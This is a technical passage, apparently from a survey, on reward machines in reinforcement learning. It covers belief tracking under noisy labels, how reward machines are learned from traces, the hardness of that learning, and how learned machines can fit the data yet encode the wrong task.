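Independent updating also goes wrong when the same uncertainty comes up repeatedly. In Li, Chen and colleagues' Gold Mining task, a robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. The four rightmost cells of a small grid contain gold, and two cells nearer the depot contain iron pyrite, which looks similar. The robot can't tell the two apart for certain, but it has an estimate for each cell.

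Suppose the robot digs in a cell that it gives a 0.3 chance of containing gold. Independent updating correctly sets the belief that the robot has gold to 0.3. If the robot digs there again, the belief rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 0.97 for ten digs. The true probability is still 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. A belief of 0.51 would be correct for two digs in different cells with independent contents.

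Parac and colleagues show the same effect in the office. The agent reaches the coffee machine's cell, the 99% sensor fires, and the belief in u₁ rises to 0.65. The agent then keeps trying to walk left into a wall. It stays in the same cell, but the sensor fires each time, and the belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.96.

The correct belief depends on how the sensor errs. If it always gives the same reading in the same cell, the second and third alarms add no information, and 0.65 remains correct. If its errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of coffee above 0.9999 after three alarms in one cell. Independent updating gives 0.96, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

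The mismatch is larger when readings conflict. Suppose the errors are independent and the sensor fires once, then stays silent on the next step in the same cell. The two readings cancel out, so the probability of coffee should go back to 2 in 108, or about 2%. Independent updating keeps it at 65% because it treats two readings of the same cell as separate chances to pick up coffee.

In a small grid, a designer can fix this by updating the belief only on the first visit to each cell, or the first dig. Li, Chen and colleagues note that several earlier methods do this. The fix doesn't work for a robot with a camera, which never receives exactly the same image twice, so it would have to recognize which images show the same thing.

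### What the agents learned to do

Li, Chen and colleagues tested the three methods on Gold Mining and three harder tasks. In Traffic Light, a car has to fetch a package and return home. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection, and the penalty for running a red light comes only when it gets home. In Kitchen, a cleaning robot can't see which of its three chores need doing until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a robot car has to touch the pillar of a named colour, out of 18 possible colours, and then enter a portal.

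For each of the three harder tasks, they collected 2,000 episodes from an agent that moved at random, and labelled every step with the true propositions and machine state. This gave about 103,000 steps for Traffic Light, 397,000 for Kitchen and 3.7 million for Colour Matching. They trained the models for all three methods on the same data. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the models also kept learning from new data while the agent trained, so a shortage of examples can't explain the failures there. Gold Mining used fixed estimates for each cell instead of trained models.

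The results are averages over eight runs. History-based prediction came close to an agent with access to the true labels on every task, both in learning speed and in final performance. A recurrent network without a reward machine made little progress on any of them. The other two methods each failed on some tasks:

| Task | Naive tracking | Independent updating | History-based prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
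| Gold Mining | often digs up pyrite nearby and takes it to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and finishes the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | enters and finishes the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

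In Gold Mining, the robot gives one pyrite cell a 0.6 chance of containing gold. Naive tracking rounds this up to certainty, so after one dig the tracked machine state is "has gold" and the robot heads for the depot.

In Traffic Light, the light is red less than half the time, so when the car reverses through, the most likely label is "no violation". Naive tracking therefore never records a violation, however often the car does this. Li, Chen and colleagues predicted this behaviour in their 2022 paper. Independent updating does record the risk, so if the light is red 40% of the time, one blind crossing raises the belief in a violation from 0 to 0.4.

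The result is the opposite in Kitchen. Each of the three chores has a 1/3 chance of already being done at the start. With independent updating, every step outside the kitchen counts as a new 1/3 chance, so after t steps the belief that a given chore has been done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps this is 0.98 for each chore and about 0.95 for all three together, while the true probability that all three are done is 1/27, or about 4%. The robot receives a small penalty for opening the kitchen door and for doing each chore, so if it believes the kitchen is clean, it has no reason to go in.

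Naive tracking succeeds in Kitchen because its error sends the robot into the kitchen, where it immediately finds out which chores are already done. Each chore is more likely to need doing than not, so the tracked machine state is "nothing done yet", even when some chores were done before the robot entered.

The independence assumption also fits Traffic Light much better than Kitchen. The light keeps changing, so its colour on one crossing is little evidence of its colour on a later one, whereas dirty dishes in Kitchen stay dirty until someone washes them. A designer could use this difference to judge in advance whether independent updating is safe for a given proposition.

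Training on true rewards makes it possible to learn the right behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. All these agents trained on true rewards, and their bad habits lowered their scores, but training didn't remove the habits. The tracked machine state probably hid the cause. With naive tracking, digging up pyrite leads to the same machine state as digging up gold, so it is harder for the agent to learn that pyrite is worthless. In Traffic Light, the penalty arrives long after the crossing, and the tracked state doesn't record the violation that caused it.

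An agent can sometimes work around a poor estimate of the machine state, as in Colour Matching. On a fixed set of 100 random test episodes, only history-based prediction estimated the state well. But the detectors were unsure mostly when the car was close to the distance that counts as touching a pillar, so agents using the other two methods could avoid the uncertainty by driving closer. Accuracy on random behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a trained agent will do.

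### What history-based prediction needs

History-based prediction performs best but requires the most from the designer. To train the predictor, Li, Chen and colleagues needed the true machine state at every step of 2,000 episodes, which they obtained by running the true labelling function in a simulator. The agent then needed true rewards throughout its training. Parac and colleagues point out that the method therefore can't be used where nobody has correct labels.

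The predictor also works for only one reward machine. It outputs probabilities for that machine's states, so a predictor for the coffee task can't track a task that involves mail, even if the same detectors would work for both. Naive tracking and independent updating need only labels, so they can reuse a detector for any machine with the same vocabulary and can get labels from a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o.

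Rare events are also a problem. If a transition in the machine occurs in one random episode out of 1,000, the predictor will get about two examples of it from 2,000 episodes. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that deploying the method could then lead to poor outcomes. Designers often use transitions to mark accidents, so the transitions that matter most for safety may be among the rarest in the data.

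These requirements fit a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in the real world with only its sensors. The simulator can supply true labels and rewards throughout training. The predictor must then work despite any differences between the simulator and the real world, which these experiments didn't test.

### Rewards computed from uncertain labels

Without true rewards, the agent has to train on rewards computed from its own labels. Parac and colleagues do this with independent updating. Their tasks give 1 for success and −1 for failure, and they replace these rewards with changes in belief. If b is the belief before a step and b′ the belief after it, the reward for the step is

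[b′(success) − b(success)] − [b′(failure) − b(failure)].

In the main tests on the coffee task, only the coffee sensor is noisy. Suppose its alarms are right 80% of the time. An agent that visits the coffee machine once and then reaches the office raises its belief in success from 0 to 0.8, so it receives a reward of 0.8. If it stays at the machine for one more alarm by bumping into a wall, its belief in u₁ rises to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The tests use a discount factor of 0.99, so the extra step reduces this reward by 1%, to about 0.95. The agent therefore receives more reward for delivering the same coffee one step later.

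This does little harm when the coffee is really there. It is dangerous in a place like the doorway with the poster, where the sensor fires every time. Three steps there would bring the belief to 0.99, and the agent could then collect almost the full reward at the office without any coffee.

Parac and colleagues acknowledge that the belief can be too high but report little practical effect in their experiments. Their main tests used simulated sensors with fixed error rates, so there was no particular spot for agents to exploit. The agents also did not rely on noisy labels alone, because the environment gave them accurate signals of when an episode had ended and whether they had reached the goal, as a human supervisor might.

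Random false alarms can also be worth exploiting if real coffee is far away. Suppose the reward comes from the detected labels, and the sensor gives a false "coffee" on 1% of steps. An agent can stand next to the office, wait for a false alarm, and then step in. With γ = 0.9, this strategy has an expected return of about 0.08, which is far below the 0.73 for fetching coffee from nearby but slightly above the return for a trip of 25 moves. A higher discount factor would increase the return from waiting, but also the return from the long trip.

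In a harder version of the coffee task, Parac and colleagues made the sensors for coffee, the office and decorations noisy. Agents with the correct handwritten machine then had a new problem, because false alarms for "coffee" moved some of the belief from u₀ to u₁, and false alarms for "office" moved some of that on to success. The system ends an episode when at least half of the belief is on success or failure, so some episodes probably ended before the agent had done anything useful.

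With the 99% sensors from earlier, four false alarms are enough for the episode to end as a delivery. Two false "coffee" readings raise the belief in u₁ to 0.88. An "office" reading is right only 48% of the time, so a false one moves 0.42 of the belief to success. A second false "office" reading raises the belief in success to 0.64, and the episode ends.

Ignoring weak alarms is not safe either. Parac and colleagues tested sensors whose alarms were right 80% of the time, accepting a proposition only if its probability passed a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.7 accepted every alarm and worked well. A threshold of 0.9 rejected every alarm, so the agent never treated any proposition as true. The usual threshold of 0.5 would also reject every alarm from the 99% office sensor, since those alarms are right only 48% of the time. The agent would then never register that it was in the office.

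A further experiment used simple classifiers, trained on 1,000 random episodes, in place of the simulated sensors. On the F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector, the coffee classifier averaged 0.94, the office classifier 0.72 and the decoration classifier 0.59. Even with the correct reward machine, the agents' final performance was clearly below the best possible.

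### Checking a reward against the truth

Li, Klassen and colleagues trained agents without true rewards and scored them using both the learned labels and the true ones. Comparing the two scores shows whether training favoured errors in the learned labels. In the grid world, the rewards computed from the learned labels were almost identical to the true rewards. On the robot-arm tasks they were less accurate, but whenever an agent's score improved under the learned labels, it also improved under the true ones.

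The network that predicted rewards for whole tasks failed this check on the robot arm. Someone who looked only at its predicted rewards would have concluded that the agents were doing well.

The difference suggests that a reward machine can limit the damage from imperfect labels but not remove the risk. Li, Klassen and colleagues list reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designer didn't intend, among the limitations of their system. A designer without access to true labels could have a person judge a sample of the trained agent's episodes. The sample should come from late in training, because an agent that has learned to exploit a false label will produce that error far more often than the random behaviour used to test the classifier.

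Most research in this area still assumes correct labels. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains agents on many temporal-logic tasks at once, makes the same assumption and names uncertain labels as an open problem. One difficulty it raises is reward shaping, which gives the agent small extra rewards for progress through the task. These rewards normally depend on the current machine state, so it isn't obvious how to compute them when the agent has only a belief about that state. The paper suggests averaging over the possible states.

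Parac and colleagues use such an average. They give each machine state u a value Φ(u) that is higher the closer it is to success, and weight these values by the belief:

Φ(b) = Σᵤ b(u) Φ(u).

The extra reward for a step is γΦ(b′) − Φ(b), where b and b′ are the agent's beliefs before and after the step. If Φ is 1 in u₀ and 2 in u₁, a belief of 0.65 in u₁ gives Φ(b) = 1.65. In tests on the coffee task, this sped up learning and slightly improved the final result. This form of shaping doesn't change which policies are best under the original reward. If that reward comes from a detector that mistakes a poster for coffee, the best policy is still to walk past the poster and into the office, and shaping may help the agent learn that policy sooner.

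## Can a reward machine be learned from traces instead of written by hand?

If the environment already gives the right rewards, an algorithm can infer a reward machine from them. The rewards might come from a simulator whose code the agent can't see, or from a person who judges each episode. These rewards still specify the task. The learned machine shows their structure and gives the agent the memory it needs to earn them.

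A machine fits a trace if it outputs the recorded rewards when it reads the trace's labels. For tasks that end in success or failure, Parac and colleagues sort traces by outcome. The machine must finish in its success state after a successful episode, in its failure state after a failed one, and in neither after an unfinished one.

A tree-shaped reward machine with one state for every prefix of every trace reproduces all the recorded rewards, but it makes no prediction for any other sequence. Most algorithms therefore look for the smallest machine that fits the traces, in the hope that a simple machine will also fit new ones.

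### Four traces from the coffee task

Suppose an algorithm is given the propositions "coffee", "office" and "decoration" but not the task. A machine with two working states has six transitions to fill in, one for each pair of state and label. Each transition can lead to either working state, to success or to failure, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 such machines. The traces below omit empty labels, and each one contradicts the algorithm's current machine.

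| New trace | Outcome | Machine's prediction | Revised machine | Two-state machines that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {coffee}, {office} | success | none yet | one state, where {office} leads to success | 512 |
| {office} | unfinished | success | {coffee} and {office} both lead from u₀ to u₁, and {office} leads from u₁ to success | 128 |
| {office}, {office} | unfinished | success | {office} now leaves u₀ unchanged | 64 |
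| {coffee}, {decoration} | failure | unfinished | {decoration} leads from u₁ to failure | 16 |

The first machine rewards any visit to the office, but the second trace is a counterexample. No machine with one working state can fit both traces, because {office} would have to end the episode in one trace but not the other.

At this point 128 machines with two working states fit the traces, and the algorithm has no way to pick out the correct one. The machine in the table also rewards two visits to the office without coffee, which the third trace rules out. After the fourth trace, two more would leave only the correct machine: {decoration}, which ends in failure, and {coffee}, {coffee}, {office}, which ends in success.

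### Why the smallest machine is hard to find

The number of candidate machines grows very quickly with the number of states and labels. Six working states and nine labels allow 8⁵⁴ machines, or about 6 × 10⁴⁸. A good algorithm doesn't check them one by one, but in the worst case, every known algorithm's search still grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

Deciding whether any reward machine with at most k states fits a given set of traces is NP-complete. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that the corresponding problem for finite automata is NP-hard, and Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that his result carries over to reward machines. A program can easily check a proposed machine by running the traces through it. But an algorithm that could always find a fitting machine in polynomial time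 would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

Accepting a machine that is somewhat too large doesn't help. In *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, Pitt and Warmuth (1993) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton with fewer than optᵏ states, where opt is the smallest possible number and k is any constant. For example, no such algorithm can guarantee that it will always stay below the square of the smallest number, which is 100 states when 10 are enough.

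*Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) strengthened this to a factor of n¹⁻ᵋ, for a sample of size n and any small positive ε. A tree that memorises the whole sample is at most about n times the minimum size, so in the worst case no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to do much better than memorising.

### Learning with a teacher

The problem becomes much easier if the learner can ask questions. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, finds the smallest automaton with a polynomial number of queries to a teacher. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, describe its two types of query:

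- A membership query asks whether the automaton should accept a particular sequence.
- An equivalence query asks whether the learner's current automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

Membership queries let the learner choose which traces to ask about. In the coffee example, asking about the trace {office}, {office} would have cut the 128 candidates to 64, without waiting for the agent to produce that trace by chance.

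An agent can answer some membership queries by acting out the sequence and observing the reward. But some sequences are impossible. In the office grid, the agent can't produce {coffee}, {office} without an empty label in between, because the coffee machine and the office aren't next to each other. Other sequences are possible but require skills the agent hasn't learned yet.

The agent can't answer equivalence queries because it doesn't know the true machine. It can only report that it hasn't found a counterexample yet. If the current machine is wrong about one episode in 1,000, there is a 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61% chance that 500 episodes will reveal no error.

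Gaon and Brafman used an agent as the teacher. It answered membership queries by trying to reproduce the queried sequence, and equivalence queries by searching its past traces. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues warn that this can lead to wrong guesses in large environments, where the agent is unlikely to have seen the relevant trace.

### Learning the machine and the policy together

Most methods instead work with whatever traces the agent produces while it trains. Xu and colleagues' method, JIRP, repeats four steps:

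1. The agent plays an episode, using the current machine to track its progress, and records the labels and rewards.
2. The algorithm runs the labels through the machine. If the predicted rewards match the recorded ones, the agent plays another episode.
3. If they don't match, the algorithm stores the trace as a counterexample and looks for the smallest machine that fits all the stored traces.
4. The agent starts learning its action values again with the new machine.

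In the third step, the algorithm writes a logical formula that can be true only if some machine with k states fits the traces. It starts with k = 1 and passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for variable values that make the formula true. If no such values exist, the algorithm tries k = 2, then k = 3, and so on. The first solution gives the transitions and rewards of a smallest machine that fits the traces.

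Xu and colleagues reduce the work by collecting counterexamples for several episodes before inferring a new machine. They also keep the action values for any state of the new machine that is equivalent to a state of the old one. The search for the smallest machine still doesn't scale to large problems, so in their experiments they replaced it with a version of RPNI, an older algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

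RPNI starts with a tree that represents the traces exactly and merges pairs of states as long as the result still fits the traces. Suppose one trace is {coffee}, {office}, with a reward of 1 at the end, and another is just {office}, with no reward. RPNI can't merge the starting state with the state after {coffee}, because {office} earns a reward only from the latter. It can merge the starting state with the state after {office}, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. This merge is correct, but another might not be, and the final machine may be larger than necessary.

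On four office tasks, agents using this method reached the best possible performance within 150,000 steps. Two comparison methods reached only 60% of that in 200,000 steps, although one of them remembered which propositions had occurred. In a driving task, a car had to stop for exactly one time step at intersections on ordinary roads and not stop at all on priority roads. The method solved this within 100,000 steps, while the comparison methods earned almost no reward in up to two million steps.

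### Induction by logic programming

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' method, ISA, also learns from counterexamples but uses outcomes instead of rewards. It starts with a machine that has no transitions. A trace is a counterexample if the agent succeeds or fails without the machine reaching the matching state, or if the machine reaches a success or failure state before the episode ends.

After each counterexample, ISA calls ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The rules describe the machine's transitions, with conditions such as "coffee and not office". With the office's eight propositions, that condition covers 64 of the 256 possible labels. If no set of rules fits all the counterexamples, ISA adds a state and tries again, so the learned machine has as few states as possible under the chosen limit on the number of transitions between two states.

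The search could waste much of its time on machines that differ only in the names of their states. One of the test tasks, getting a gem in a crafting world, needs a machine with eight states. Six of them are neither the start state nor the success state, so they can be named in 6! = 720 ways. ISA avoids this duplication by fixing an order for the names.

The averages below come from 20 runs per task and show how quickly learning gets harder. The state counts include the success state and, in the office tasks, the failure state.

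| Task | States | Counterexamples | Total time spent learning machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | 4 | 8.7 | 0.4 seconds |
| Coffee and mail to the office | 6 | 29.0 | 19 seconds |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 6 | 54.9 | 163 seconds |
| Get a gem | 8 | 116.8 | 6,179 seconds |

For the gem task, the figures cover only 11 of the 20 runs because ILASP hit its two-hour limit in the other nine. On tasks where it finished in time, agents with learned machines eventually did about as well as agents with handwritten ones.

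Each new machine also disrupts the agent's training. In these experiments, an agent using the standard learning method for reward machines discarded all its action values whenever the machine changed. A hierarchical method recovered faster. It learns a separate policy for each condition on a transition, so an agent that knows how to reach the coffee machine can reuse that policy in any reward machine where "coffee" appears.

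### When the smallest machine is the wrong target

Under partial observation, the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards may be useless to the agent. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues show this in *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) with CookieWorld, where pressing a button puts a cookie in either the green room or the blue one. One proposition is true when the agent has just eaten a cookie, so a machine with one state reproduces every reward. But a one-state machine keeps no record of the past, so an agent in the hallway can't tell from it whether there is a cookie or which room it has already checked.

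Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for a machine that helps to predict what the agent will see next. They call a machine perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does:

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ).

A perfect machine for CookieWorld has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. If the agent presses the button and finds the green room empty, the machine moves to "cookie in the blue room". Any policy that is optimal with a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem.

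Estimating all these probabilities would take a lot of computation, especially if the observations are images. The algorithm instead records which labels follow which. For a machine state u and a label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that have come directly after σ while the machine was in u. The machine's loss is the sum of log |N(u, σ)| over all the steps in the training traces.

In the hallway, for example, the one-state machine allows five next labels: the button room, and the green and blue rooms with or without a cookie. Each such step adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 to the total that the algorithm minimizes. In the state "cookie in the green room", only three labels are possible, because the green room must contain the cookie and the blue room can't, so the step adds only ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A machine that tracks the cookie's location therefore scores better, even though the extra states make no difference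 to the predicted rewards.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared several ways of minimising this objective, with ten minutes per problem. Exact solvers did well on small sets of traces. On all 30 problems with a million training steps, a simple local search matched or beat every other method. It starts with a random machine, tries every machine that differs from it in one transition, and moves to the best of them. It repeats this until no change helps, then starts again from another random machine.

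The agents first moved at random for 200,000 steps to collect traces, then learned a machine with at most ten states and a policy to go with it. Whenever a label appeared that the machine had ruled out, the algorithm searched for a new machine. The agents reached an optimal policy in CookieWorld and a near-optimal one in SymbolWorld. Neural networks that received the same labels, most of them with recurrent memory, made little progress.

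### Separate machines for rewards and transitions

In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) return to looking for the smallest machine, but they look for two, a reward machine and a transition machine. In their example, an agent that sees only the area it is in must fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room.

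The smallest reward machine has two states, for before and after the toilet. It doesn't record whether the agent has the key, so an agent in the corridor can't tell whether the locked door will open. A transition machine records this. It reads labels like a reward machine, but outputs the next observation instead of a reward. Moving from the corridor towards the locked room leaves the agent in the corridor if the machine is in its "no key" state, and takes the agent into the room if it is in its "key" state. The policy depends on the observation and on the states of both machines.

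Wu and colleagues infer the transition machine first and add its state to the recorded observations, which keeps the reward machine small. Suppose entering the locked room earns a reward. The same move from the corridor would earn it only when the agent had the key, so an algorithm given only the original observations would add states to the reward machine to track the key. Once the observations include "key" or "no key", the reward machine doesn't need those states.

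They learn both machines with another version of RPNI and compare it with two earlier methods, one based on hidden Markov models and the other on integer programming.

| Grid | Wu and colleagues | Hidden Markov models | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 | 104 | 5.3 |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 | over 6,000 | about 5,500 |
| 5 × 5 | 56.1 | timed out | timed out |

On a random 25 × 25 grid, the method found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. Without information from the transition machine, the reward machine had 15 states when learned from 10,000 traces and 218 when learned from only 1,000.

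The method finds the smallest correct machines in polynomial time if the traces are informative enough. This is consistent with the hardness results, which allow for any set of traces. Wu and colleagues require the traces to cover every state and transition of the true machine, and to show a difference in output between any two trace prefixes that lead to different states. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a user who doesn't know the true machine can't check it. The method also works only in deterministic environments, so it doesn't cover CookieWorld, where the cookie appears in a random room.

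### What the convergence guarantees assume

Xu and colleagues prove that if JIRP uses an exact search for the smallest machine, it converges with probability 1 to a machine that agrees with the true one on every label sequence the agent can produce, and then to an optimal policy. The version of RPNI in their experiments doesn't have this guarantee.

The theorem requires episodes of at least 2^(m+1) × (k + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and k the number of machine states. With the office's 108 cells and the four states of the coffee task's reward machine, including success and failure, the minimum is about 3 × 10³³ steps, while Xu and colleagues' office episodes lasted 1,000 steps.

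Much shorter episodes would be enough, by an argument that *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses for a related problem. The shortest route on which the true machine and a wrong one give different rewards never repeats a combination of cell, true machine state and wrong machine state. If it did, cutting out the loop would give a shorter route with the same disagreement at the end. The wrong machine has at most four states, because the algorithm picks the smallest machine that fits, and the true machine, which has four states, always fits. The route therefore has at most 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 steps.

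Finding such a route can take a long time. The proof relies on the agent eventually trying every possible route, and an agent that moves at random has only about a one in a million chance (1 in 4¹⁰) of taking a particular route of ten moves.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that ISA can encounter only finitely many counterexamples, because each one permanently rules out the current machine and the size limit allows only finitely many machines. Learning therefore stops eventually, but the final machine may still be wrong even though it fits every trace the agent produces.

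Toro Icarte and colleagues give a weaker guarantee. If the agent keeps trying every action and the data grows without limit, a perfect machine minimizes the learning objective, but an imperfect one can too. Their example is a hidden force that usually pulls the agent down when it tries to go up, and a button that switches the force off. The button changes how likely the agent is to reach a cookie but not which labels can follow which, so a machine that ignores the button does as well on the objective as one that tracks it.

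All these results assume correct labels, since even one false label can mean that no machine fits the traces. They also assume that a suitable machine exists within the size limit. No reward machine can express the task of matching N A's with N C's, so an algorithm without a size limit would keep meeting counterexamples with larger N and adding states to fit them.

### Too few successes to learn from

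The traces come from the agent's own behaviour, so in the coffee task every recorded reward is 0 until the first delivery. Before that, a one-state machine that always outputs 0 fits every trace, so JIRP has no counterexample to learn from and the agent has no machine to guide it towards the reward.

ISA doesn't learn a machine until the agent has succeeded once. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that when it started earlier, in tasks where failure is common, the algorithm kept refining the routes to failure. If a random episode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the agent has a 37% chance of never succeeding in 10,000 episodes, the number they used for their grid worlds.

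Training on 50 random office layouts at once, or 100 in the crafting world, made early success more likely because some layouts take the agent only a few moves. A reward machine learned in those layouts can then guide the agent in harder ones. This approach requires a simulator that can generate many versions of the same task.

A single successful trace is also consistent with several tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds after {mail}, {coffee}, {B}, {office}. The task could be just to visit the office, or to visit some or all of the other three places first, in that order, which makes 2³ = 8 possibilities. The learner needs unfinished traces to rule out the wrong ones. In the gem task, ISA needed an average of 1.2 successful traces and 115.6 unfinished ones.

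Some errors are much easier to discover than others. If the reward machine wrongly predicts a reward for going straight to the office, the agent goes there, gets nothing, and produces a counterexample. But one candidate in the worked example wrongly predicts failure after a second visit to the coffee machine. This gives the agent a reason to avoid that visit, so the error may go unnoticed until a random exploratory move reveals it.

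A reward machine can also be learned from an agent that can already do the task. Shehab and colleagues infer both the machine and the labelling function from its behaviour, without seeing any rewards or labels. If the agent acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, the machine must be in different states. For example, at the office doorway, the agent goes in if it has coffee and turns back if it doesn't. A SAT solver looks for a labelling function and a machine that assign the two histories in every such pair to different states. The method needs a model of the environment and the probability of each of the agent's actions after every history up to a certain length. For the 108-cell office and a limit of four machine states, the length that Shehab and colleagues prove sufficient is again 1,728 steps.

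## Why can a learned machine fit every trace and still be the wrong task?

An algorithm learns from traces of a particular environment, and the layout of that environment can hide part of the task. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office that the agent can reach only through the coffee room. The task is to get coffee and then go to the office, but the layout puts {coffee} before {office} in every trace.

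In the worked example with four traces, the algorithm had to add a second working state because of an unrewarded visit to the office without coffee. In this building, no agent can make such a visit, so a machine with one working state, where {office} leads to success, fits every trace that can occur. The correct machine also fits them but has two working states, so an algorithm that looks for the smallest machine returns the wrong one, however many episodes it learns from. This error is called overgeneralisation, because the learned machine accepts behaviour that the true task would not reward.

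The error does no harm until someone opens a second door, from the corridor straight into the office. Suppose the route through the coffee room takes six moves and the new route takes two. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Source of the reward | Through the coffee room | Through the new door |
|---|---|---|
| True task | 0.59 | 0 |
| Learned machine | 0.59 | 0.90 |

If the environment still gives the true rewards, the agent's first trip through the new door is a counterexample, and the algorithm can correct the machine. But if the learned machine is now the only source of reward, the trip can't produce a counterexample.

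### Adding traces that cannot happen

One proposed repair is to give the algorithm negative examples, which are label sequences that the environment can't produce and the machine must therefore not accept. Parac and colleagues point to this repair, which comes from *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2024). The user has to choose the maximum length l of these sequences, and the coffee room example shows why this is hard.

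Leave out empty labels and decorations, so that the impossible sequences are the ones that start with {office}. The algorithm has to decide where {office} leads when the agent has no coffee:

| Maximum length l | Where {office} can lead without coffee | Possible error once the second door is open |
|---|---|---|
| no negative examples | success | rewards going straight in |
| 1 | same state, "has coffee" or failure | may reward entering the office twice |
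| 2 | same state or failure | may fail an agent that visits the office first |
| 3 | failure | always fails an agent that visits the office first |

With l = 2, the correct machine is one of two that fit. Raising l to 3 makes the sequence {office}, {coffee}, {office} a negative example, which rules out the correct machine. The building can't produce this sequence, but an agent that looked into the office, went back for coffee and then delivered it would have done the task to the designer's satisfaction. The learned machine would give that agent no reward.

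The user can't work out the right length without knowing the true machine. Longer tasks generally need longer negative examples, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. Nine labels give 81 sequences of length 2, 59,049 of length 5 and about 3.5 billion of length 10. In practice, the algorithm may also have to treat every sequence it hasn't seen as impossible, including some that are possible but that the agent hasn't tried yet.

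Even a good choice of l relies on an assumption about the task. The designer may have only wanted the agent to reach the office, and the coffee room just happened to be on the way. The traces and rewards would be the same, but the negative example {office} would add a condition the designer never wanted.

An earlier version of the method, *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019), learns an automaton from the events an agent encounters and removes any sequence of l transitions that doesn't appear in the data. With a higher l, the automaton matches the data more exactly but takes longer to learn. The paper uses l = 2, so the data only constrains which events can directly follow a given event.

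Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, including the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to find a key and open a door. In five of seven tasks based on Minecraft, the learned automaton had more states than the true task needed, yet the agents still learned all seven. The researchers explain that extra routes in the automaton do no harm because the agent eventually learns from the game's own reward to avoid the bad ones. This makes the method useful for exploration, but it doesn't show that the automaton could replace the game's reward.

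A simpler remedy for the coffee room is to collect traces in several buildings. A building with a direct door to the office would supply the missing trace, labeled with the correct outcome. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained on many random layouts to make early successes more likely, and that could help here too.

A designer can also describe the building separately from the task. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (2025) gives the agent a second automaton of causal knowledge about events in the environment. In a small office world, an agent with this automaton learned never to open a certain door and reached the best reward sooner. In the coffee-room building, the automaton would record that the office always comes after the coffee. This would show the designer that the traces can't determine whether the task requires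 coffee, although the automaton couldn't determine that either.

### Why finite data cannot settle the task

The coffee room is an extreme case, because even unlimited data from that building would not be enough to identify the task. But any finite set of traces fits more than one task. If the longest trace has L labels, we can add a step counter that stops at L to the correct machine. The new machine can give the same rewards as the correct one for the first L steps and any rewards after that. It still has finitely many states, and it fits every trace.

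Looking for the smallest machine avoids absurd candidates like this one. It works well if the true task has a small machine and the traces show every distinction that matters. Wu and colleagues' guarantee requires traces that distinguish every two states of the true machine, and the coffee-room building can't produce them. The search measures only a machine's size and its fit to the data, neither of which depends on what the designer wants in situations the data doesn't cover.

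Toro Icarte and colleagues also discuss choosing the machine whose optimal policy earns the most reward. This takes much more computation, because the algorithm has to find an optimal policy for every candidate. It wouldn't help in the coffee-room building either, since the one-state and two-state machines lead to the same deliveries and the same reward.

Too strong a preference for small machines can also cause errors that the traces could have prevented. Because trace labels can be wrong, Parac and colleagues' algorithm may leave some traces unexplained, at a penalty. It minimises the length of the machine's rules plus the total penalty. When the task was to deliver coffee and mail, they found that low penalties produced very compact machines, and agents using them could not solve the task reliably.

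### Three A's in training, four afterwards

Some tasks have no correct reward machine, so any machine learned for them must eventually fail. One such task is matching N A's with N C's, where any label out of order counts as a failure. Suppose the training data contains every trace with at most three A's before the B.

The smallest machine that fits has seven working states, four for the number of A's seen (0 to 3) and three for the number of C's owed (3 to 1), plus success and failure. The data determines every transition except one, which is where a fourth A leads from "3 seen". It can lead to any of the nine states, so nine machines of the same size fit all the data. The correct sequence with four A's and four C's shows that they are all wrong:

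| A fourth A leads to | Result on A, A, A, A, B, C, C, C, C |
|---|---|
| "3 seen" | success at the third C, one too early |
| "2 seen" or "1 seen" | success at the second or first C |
| "0 seen" | the same as if there had been no A's |
| "3 owed", "2 owed" or "1 owed" | failure at the B |
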